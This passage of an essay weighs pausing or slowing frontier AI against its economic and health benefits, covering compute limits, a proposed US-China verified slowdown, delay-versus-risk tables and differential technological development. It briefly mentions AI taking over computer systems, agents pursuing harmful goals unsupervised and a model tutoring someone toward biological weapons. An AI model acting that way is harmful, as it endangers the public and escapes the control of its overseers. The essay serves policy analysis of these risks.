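The forecasts suggest that society shouldn't count on an early warning. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. If such an event happens, the experts put the chance that it comes by 2031 at one in four. This implies about a 16 percent chance of such an event by 2031, and several forecasters expect superintelligence by then.

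### Accumulated computing power

A pause could make later progress more sudden. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* describes a case in which AI training stops while engineers keep improving chips and algorithms. When the pause ends, developers can use all these advances at once, before society has had a chance to get used to intermediate systems. In the worst case, the pause lasts until people can run superintelligence on an ordinary computer, when no government can control it.

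Kokotajlo accepts that this is a real problem. He says that if a slowdown agreement collapsed after some years, the world might have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as when the agreement began. If research sped up in proportion, a transition that would have taken a year would take about five weeks with ten times the computing power. The actual speedup would be smaller, because more chips don't speed up every part of research, but there could still be much less time to catch mistakes.

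He proposes making the build-up reversible. Each country would allow its rival to disable its new data centers, either by fitting them with remote switches or by building them in third countries. The United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada, so that either side could destroy the other's new machines without attacking its territory. Governments seem very unlikely to agree to this for equipment on which their economies would depend.

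A simpler remedy is to limit the number of chips. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the scenario that sets out the plan, prefers heavy restrictions on the supply of computing power and thinks they could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. This would prevent a stockpile, but it would also hold back economic growth from AI, because AI workers run on the same chips. Faster growth during a slowdown therefore means that more computing power is available if the slowdown fails.

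Limits on chips would not help if researchers found a far more efficient way to train AI. Another commenter thinks such a discovery is likely and wants governments to restrict the publication of AI research, as the United States has done with research on military radar and nuclear weapons. *AI 2040* recommends publishing the research so that outsiders can check what companies are doing. Kokotajlo replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he was open to stricter rules if they had enough political support.

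The effect of a pause enforced through data centers depends heavily on how much algorithmic progress requires large computers. A defender of the plan estimates that about 90 percent of it does, in which case limiting computing power also slows the search for better algorithms. If the figure is much lower, the pause would gradually stop working.

### Slowing down alone

A country that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival. For the United States the obvious rival is China, and the hardware gap gives some idea of how long the United States could slow down before China caught up. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) found that one of China's largest AI data centers has a small fraction of the computing capacity of the world's largest, which is in the United States. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far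 fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more power for the same work.

The comparison covers only two sites, and China could combine several. Still, it suggests that a months-long pause in the United States would not by itself put China ahead in computing power.

Kokotajlo adds that Chinese developers rely heavily on American advances, so slowing the United States would slow China too. He now recommends that the United States regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. But the lead shrinks as a unilateral slowdown continues, which is why some safety rules backfire in Gan's model.

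Two American efforts to stop frontier development would face this problem. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026). Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

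The other effort is a lawsuit that Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. It seeks to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026), the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the companies' own warnings about the danger. A court order covering all five companies would remove much of the commercial pressure among them, but a California court cannot stop developers in China.

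A long delay could also change who has power when superintelligence arrives. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* estimates that the future is worth 30 to 50 percent more if AI arrives on a medium timeline than on a short one, mainly because a very fast transition could concentrate power in a few hands. It also estimates that the future is worth 55 to 90 percent more on a medium timeline than on a long one, because authoritarian governments such as China's would gain influence during a long delay. These estimates imply that delay improves the future up to a point and then makes it worse. They exclude any effect of delay on the risk of an AI takeover.

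### An agreement between rivals

Because of these problems, most supporters of a long slowdown want an international agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that all the relevant companies and governments would have to coordinate to halt the race. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes such an agreement in more detail. Its central recommendation, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), is a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, which other major powers would join.

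In the scenario, the two governments forbid rapid self-improvement by AI, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Each country regulates its own companies and inspects the other's data centers. Kokotajlo thinks this is feasible because about 99 percent of the computing power that matters for AI is in large facilities that governments could declare. He estimates that the inspection equipment would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center.

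One commenter pointed out that if both governments knew a very efficient way to build superintelligence, either could still cheat by running it in secret. Inspectors who can count the chips in a data center would have little chance of finding a small program in a military basement. The agreement would then hold only if each government feared its own AI enough to leave it switched off.

The plan pauses AI at the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s. In its scenario, the economy grows by about 85 percent a year in 2032–33, far above the threshold for explosive growth, and growth is later limited to one doubling a year. If the scenario is realistic, delaying superintelligence by ten years need not delay explosive growth by ten years, and the loss from caution is much smaller than in models with a single launch date. People who doubt that AI at that level could transform the economy so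 quickly should expect a larger loss from the delay.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues put the chance of something like this agreement at only 5 to 20 percent. In November 2026 they published a further proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Kokotajlo had earlier suggested a similar rule, under which companies would use 80 percent of their computing power to serve customers and 20 percent for research. Such a rule would leave existing products in place, and one government could introduce it without a treaty.

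### How pauses can backfire

Besides the build-up of computing power, Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm, though most have a possible remedy.

| How a pause could backfire | Reply |
|---|---|
| It comes too early, looks pointless and uses up public support. | Begin it when AI reaches a set level of ability, such as doing all AI research. |
| The rules create paperwork and leave the real danger alone. | Limit something inspectors can measure, such as computing power. |
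| Developers move abroad or work in secret. | Include every country with large data centers or a role in making chips. |
| An exemption for national security pushes AI into the military. | Inspect military projects too. |
| Talk of a pause intensifies competition, or countries cheat and accuse one another. | Have each side inspect the other's facilities from the start. |
| The economy shrinks and people fight over what is left. | Keep existing models in use. |
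| The world stays exposed for longer to dangers that better AI could reduce. | Pause only while the risk from AI is falling faster than those dangers accumulate. |
| Enforcement gives governments totalitarian powers. | Inspect data centers and leave private computers alone. |
| Warnings go unheeded, no disaster follows and people stop listening. | Give the risk as a probability, since a one in ten danger usually doesn't happen. |
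| Some campaigners turn violent, or AI companies unite against safety rules. | Seek support across parties and ask for specific rules that some companies could accept. |
| A temporary pause becomes permanent. | Set an end date that only a new agreement can extend. |

Some of these replies are weaker than others. Governments are least likely to allow inspections of their military projects, which may be the most dangerous. Setting the start date by AI's ability requires a good way to measure that ability, and Kokotajlo notes that AI is already too capable for METR's test, which measures how long a coding task it can complete. Exempting private computers works only as long as dangerous AI needs a data center.

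A fixed end date also conflicts with the purpose of some pauses. *AI 2040* lets the pause continue indefinitely if researchers have not solved alignment, because launching on schedule would then mean launching an unsafe system. However, this makes it more likely that the pause never ends.

Barnett also objects to enforcement on principle. He argues that society-wide caution requires coercion, and prefers a presumption in favour of freedom to innovate. Enforcing computing limits by inspecting a few hundred large buildings would restrict that freedom much less than policing what researchers may write, so the strength of his objection depends on how far computing limits would be enough without controls on research. Bostrom himself notes that even unsuccessful calls for a pause may attract money for safety research as a more acceptable alternative.

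### How much a year of delay has to achieve

Let p be the probability that AI kills everyone if developers launch it now. For someone who counts only people alive today, the earlier count of deaths puts the cost of a year's delay at 0.79 percent of them, if AI would otherwise stop all deaths at once. Those people would have benefited only if the launch had succeeded, so the delay has to lower the risk by more than

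(1 − p) × 0.79 percentage points.

At a launch risk of 10 percent, that is 0.71 points, or 7 percent of the risk.

On an impersonal view, losing a year to delay hardly matters if the future could last a billion years. The risks that matter are that humanity goes extinct from another cause that AI would have prevented, and that the pause becomes permanent. The table puts the first risk at 1 in 10,000 a year. The last column adds a 1 in 200 chance of a permanent pause, on the assumption that it would lose nearly the whole future. Each figure is the share of the launch risk that one year of delay must remove to be worthwhile.

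| Launch risk | People alive today | Impersonal, pause certain to end | Impersonal, 1 in 200 chance of permanence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 78% | 1% | 50% |
| 5 percent | 15% | 0.2% | 10% |
| 10 percent | 7% | 0.09% | 5% |
| 20 percent | 3% | 0.04% | 2% |
| 50 percent | 0.8% | 0.01% | 0.5% |

If the risk from AI is 0.38 percent, as the superforecasters estimated, a year's delay would harm existing people more than it benefited them, even if it removed the risk entirely. If the risk is 20 percent, which is Bengio's figure, the delay would need to remove only about a thirtieth of it for the benefit to them to match the harm.

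The figures in the first column would halve if AI prevented deaths gradually, as in the slower example of the earlier calculation. They would double if half of humanity survived a catastrophe, which matters because the researcher survey combined extinction with disempowerment. A 1 in 200 chance of permanence would also hurt people alive today, raising their requirement at a 10 percent launch risk from 7 to about 12 percent.

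Kokotajlo's figures, from at least 50 percent to 15 percent over ten years, imply that the risk falls by about 11 percent of its remaining value each year. At a 50 percent launch risk, this easily passes every test in the table. The result is less certain with the 2026 expert forecasts, which put the risk at 10 percent in the rapid world and 2 percent in the slow one, because it depends on how much later the slow world reaches the same abilities. If it takes ten years longer, the risk falls by about 15 percent a year, enough to justify delay even if only people now alive count. If it takes thirty years longer, the risk falls by about 5 percent a year, which is too little on that view but roughly enough on the impersonal view with a 1 in 200 chance of permanence. Both calculations attribute the whole difference between the two worlds to delay, so they probably overstate its effect.

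If Barnett is right that delay would not meaningfully lower the risk, existing people should not wait. The impersonal case for delay could hold even if the effect were very small. At a 10 percent launch risk, if the pause were certain to end, the required reduction would be less than a thousandth of the risk each year. But even a 1 in 2,000 chance that the pause becomes permanent raises that requirement about sixfold, to 0.5 percent. Nobody has measured that chance, or the effect of a small delay, nearly that precisely.

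## Speeding up some technologies and not others

A longtermist who wants growth but fears advanced AI may be able to pursue growth from other sources while slowing the most capable AI, or at least not speeding it up. Vaccines, housing and better use of existing AI could all make people better off without anyone building a more dangerous system. The appeal of this approach depends on how much growth would remain, and on whether anyone can keep the safe technologies separate from the dangerous ones.

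### Choosing the order of inventions

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, calls the general idea of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies, differential technological development. Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to stop the development of any profitable technology, because many independent governments would have to enforce the ban, and with something like a self-replicating machine a single violation could be fatal. But policy can still change which technology comes first. In biology, he wanted to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible. A world that has good vaccines before the weapons arrive is safer than one that gets the vaccines afterward, even if both end up with the same technologies.

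Speeding up only some technologies requires sorting them correctly, and Bostrom's own list shows how hard that is. In 2002 he listed superintelligence among the technologies worth getting early, because it could reduce many other dangers and people would have to face its own dangers eventually. He also saw a strong initial case for pursuing information technology as vigorously as possible. By 2026 he was recommending a pause just before the launch of superintelligence.

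In a 1955 essay quoted by Clancy, the mathematician John von Neumann argued that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that any separation between them would break down within about a decade. Clancy answers that several years may be enough. If transformative AI is close and could provide defenses against engineered viruses, delaying the viruses briefly might allow time to develop those defenses. Extra time would also help with the risk from AI itself. If safety work lowers the launch risk by 10 percent a year, five more years would cut it by about 41 percent.

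*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) considers delaying AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology together, but warns that governments may find this hard to coordinate. Delaying AI alone might still help, because AI probably carries the largest risk. But delaying it for centuries would be unwise, since safety research would have diminishing returns while other dangerous technologies had more time to arrive.

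In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Toby Ord extends the idea to all progress, including moral and institutional progress. He warns that someone who concludes that only some progress is good may have to accept that the rest is worse than progress as a whole. For example, suppose that advancing all progress by a year would do one unit of harm, but advancing some parts of it would do two units of good. If the effects simply add up, advancing the other parts must do three units of harm. Ord thinks the harmful part might include much of science, technology and the economy, which made nuclear weapons and climate change possible. Differential progress could then mean improving institutions while delaying economic growth, which is far from what Cowen wants.

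The same arithmetic can also favor growth. Ord does not claim that advancing all progress would be harmful. If advancing all progress would do one unit of good overall, including three units of harm from frontier AI, then advancing everything else would do four units of good. Ordinary growth therefore looks better to someone who thinks AI is the main danger once they separate it from AI.

### Open Philanthropy's judgment

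Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, had to decide how much to spend on promoting economic growth. *Social Returns to Productivity Growth* (Davidson 2022) estimated what a grant to ordinary research achieves.

Davidson begins with a simplified example. The world spends about $2 trillion a year on research and development, and productivity in the most advanced economies grows by about 1 percent a year. Spending another $20 billion would raise that growth to 1.01 percent for one year, and everyone's income would be 0.01 percent higher from then on. He assumes that a given percentage rise in income is worth the same to rich and poor. Over 50 years and eight billion people, the gain equals a 10 percent rise in income for 400 million people for one year. Giving the $20 billion directly to people who live on $500 a year would do as much good.

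The full calculation is less favorable. Davidson credits research with only 40 percent of productivity growth and assumes that 70 percent of the benefit spreads around the world. He raises the result by half because a more productive economy builds more machines. The remaining corrections, such as ideas getting harder to find, roughly cancel out. He estimates that a dollar of research does as much good as $45 given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. By the same measure, a dollar given to someone living on $500 a year is worth $100, and Open Philanthropy required its grants in global health and wellbeing to be worth at least $1,000 per dollar spent.

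Ordinary research therefore reached only 4.5 percent of the required standard. More optimistic assumptions, such as ideas no longer getting harder to find, raised Davidson's estimate of the return at most sevenfold, to about a third of the standard. Growth could become the top priority only if today's research hastened a technology, such as advanced AI, that greatly accelerated growth. The return could then rise more than a hundredfold. But Open Philanthropy judged that if such a technology is likely within a century, reducing its long-term risks does more good than bringing it forward.

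Davidson cites other work on AI risk for this judgment and doesn't quantify it, but a rough calculation shows why a longtermist would agree. One percent more research for a year brings technology forward by at most a hundredth of a year, or less than four days. If humanity has 10,000 good years ahead, four days are worth as much as a one-in-a-million reduction in extinction risk, and spending $20 billion on AI safety could plausibly reduce the risk by more than that. The comparison is closer if we count only people alive today. If AI prevented all deaths from the day it arrived, getting it four days sooner would save about 630,000 lives, which is worth as much to them as reducing extinction risk by about 1 in 13,000.

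If today's research doesn't affect when AI arrives, it is less valuable given the prospect of AI, because AI would soon make many of the same discoveries. Davidson's figure also leaves out any harm from research, and he says that including it could reverse the conclusion.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, still funds growth where it thinks advocacy can achieve far more than paying for research directly. In *Announcing Our New $120M Abundance & Growth Fund* (2025), it committed $120 million over three years to areas such as housing and science policy, and named energy permitting and clinical trials as possible additions. It gave more to AI safety, with $157 million in grants for technical work in 2025 alone, up from $46 million the year before, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

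### How much growth would be left

World output grows by roughly 3 percent a year. If frontier AI would have raised that to 10 percent, the world would lose seven percentage points of annual growth by giving it up. If AI would have brought explosive growth of 30 percent, the loss would be 27 points. Other sources of growth could make up part of the loss.

**Existing models.** Companies could stop building more capable AI and concentrate on using the models they have. Davidson notes that if all research stopped tomorrow, growth would continue for decades as firms learned by doing and spread existing technology. If today's models only assist with a limited set of tasks, as in the earlier example, they add about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth. If they could take over a fifth of all tasks, output would rise by at least a quarter, or about 2.3 points a year for ten years. Some important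 uses need no better model. Charlie Guthmann, commenting on Barnett's essay, expects that a merely competent model with full knowledge of the medical literature would be enough for basic care in poor countries.

Existing models carry some risk too. Clancy cites a 2023 paper by Soice and colleagues that showed how a language model could tutor someone in developing biological weapons, although critics objected that the paper didn't compare the model with an ordinary web search. A later freeze preserves more growth, but the frozen models are more dangerous. In the *AI 2040* scenario, development pauses at the level of top human experts, and growth stays explosive.

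**Specialized scientific AI.** Some systems predict the shapes of proteins or search for new materials but cannot run a company or write their own successors. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate of research returns which implies that making all research ten times as productive would eventually leave technology about twice as advanced as it would otherwise be. Over thirty years, that would add about 2.5 percentage points to annual growth. Growth would not keep accelerating, because people would still do the work of production. Trammell and Korinek similarly conclude that automating research may not transform growth by itself.

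Specialized AI tools could matter more for health than for income. In Jones's model with bounded utility, longer lives justified far more extinction risk than faster growth did. If specialized AI could produce most of the medical advances expected from general AI, it would remove most of the reason to accept the extinction risk of general AI.

**Defensive technology.** Coefficient Giving's plan against engineered pandemics consists of reusable respirators, buildings that keep pathogens out, systems that detect any pathogen, and drugs and vaccines that companies can produce quickly. These would add almost nothing to growth, but they would make it safer to wait for AI and would protect people if someone used AI to design a virus. They would not stop an AI from taking over computer systems.

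**Policies outside AI.** *28 Thoughts on Abundance and Growth*, from the Abundance and Growth Fund, compares fifty years of growth at 1 percent, which raises income by about 65 percent, with fifty years at 2 percent, which raises it by about 170 percent. Adding a full percentage point to annual growth would be an extraordinary success for any set of reforms. New York's planning department estimates that City of Yes, the city's largest zoning reform in over sixty years, will produce 80,000 homes over 15 years, but the city needs hundreds of thousands.

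Faster clinical trials would help with or without advanced AI. Guthmann says researchers basically knew by about 2000 that a molecule called IL-23 was involved in Crohn's disease, but Skyrizi, a drug that targets it, reached patients only a few years ago. The fund argues that removing such delays becomes more valuable if invention speeds up.

The table uses the optimistic figure in each case.

| Source of growth | Assumption | Extra growth per year | Share of the gain kept if AI would bring 10 percent growth | Share kept if AI would bring 30 percent growth |
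|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing models | They take over a fifth of tasks in ten years | 2.3 points | 33% | 9% |
| Specialized scientific AI | Research becomes ten times as productive, with the gains spread over thirty years | 2.5 points | 36% | 9% |
| Defensive technology | No direct effect on output | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Policies outside AI | Reforms add a full point | 1 point | 14% | 4% |

If everything went this well, the four together would keep about 80 percent of the gain from a moderate AI boom, but only about 20 percent of the gain from an explosive one. If they achieved half as much, the shares would be about 40 and 10 percent. People would lose little wellbeing by missing the explosive boom if utility is bounded, but a great deal if utility is logarithmic.

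### Whether the useful part is the dangerous part

Guy Raveh proposed a version of this policy in a February 2026 comment on Barnett's essay. He argued that most of AI's contributions to science so far had come from biological tools like AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, while language models had caused most of the problems. Developers could therefore speed up the biological tools and slow down the language models.

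Barnett disagreed. He expects AlphaFold to do much less for human health than general-purpose agents that can replace workers in many jobs. Medical progress needs people to develop, manufacture and distribute treatments as well as discover them, and a protein model helps with only a small part of that. He added that the agents' wide range of abilities is also why people fear them: "Their utility is precisely what makes them risky." He thinks removing the danger would necessarily make the agents less useful.

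Barnett is right that the two are connected. An agent that can run a laboratory unsupervised for a month could also pursue a harmful goal unsupervised for that long. Raveh's division between tools and language models also becomes less useful as general-purpose models do more of the research. If only general agents can build the factories and supply chains that new medicine needs, the 2.5 points in the table are far too optimistic.

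But the connection between value and risk doesn't have to be proportional. Suppose close supervision of agents removed nine tenths of the risk but only a third of their economic value. Barnett's statement would still be true, and most longtermists would accept the trade. If supervision instead removed a third of the risk and nine tenths of the value, they might prefer a short pause followed by full use. Differential development within AI depends on this tradeoff, which nobody has measured.

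Barnett's point about infrastructure also strengthens the case for policies outside AI. If cures must wait for trials, factories and clinics, reforms that speed these up would bring forward the benefits of any AI, including one that arrives after a pause.

### Whether ordinary growth speeds up AI

Even growth policies that have nothing to do with AI leave more money for AI research. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance*, worried that this made growth harmful, because he believed safety research needs years more than money. Apart from its effect on AI, he considered growth plainly good. He said he would prefer a world where dangerous AI was due in 2055 to one where it was due in 2035. He asked only whether a good person should pass up chances to help the economy grow, and did not suggest trying to cause recessions.

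One commenter listed the claims this argument depends on and gave them less than a 1 percent chance of all being true. Yudkowsky replied that anyone can make an event look improbable by dividing it into enough steps. Other commenters doubted that growth and AI move together. A cold war between the United States and China, for example, would slow growth but speed up military research. A slump might make voters more willing to take technological risks and less willing to cooperate.

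The effect is probably small, but a longtermist can't dismiss it for that reason. Suppose reforms raise growth by 0.1 points for ten years, spending on AI research rises in proportion, and transformative AI is ten years away. AI would then arrive at most about 18 days early. If the launch risk is 10 percent and falls by a twentieth each year, arriving 18 days early adds about 1 in 4,000 to the risk. If 10,000 good years lie ahead, that is an expected loss of two and a half years. In return, people are 1 percent richer, which on Clancy's scale adds half a percent to wellbeing at today's income. The extra income would have to last about 500 years to offset the expected loss.

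This estimate assumes that AI gets its usual share of any extra growth, but that share varies greatly between policies. Another of Yudkowsky's commenters pointed out that growth in the poorest countries adds almost nothing to AI research. Clinical trial reform also adds little. The effect of housing reform is less clear, because Open Philanthropy values it partly for letting people move to centers of innovation, and the San Francisco area is a center of AI development. Coefficient Giving also supports making energy infrastructure easier to build, which could supply data centers as well as homes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result assumes that all technologies accelerate together, so a policy that speeds up AI more than everything else would lack the protection they found in growth.

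The fund's work on state capacity, a government's ability to carry out its policies, may have the opposite effect. A government that can inspect a data center competently is better able to make AI safe, and building state capacity is close to the institutional progress that Ord suggests advancing first.
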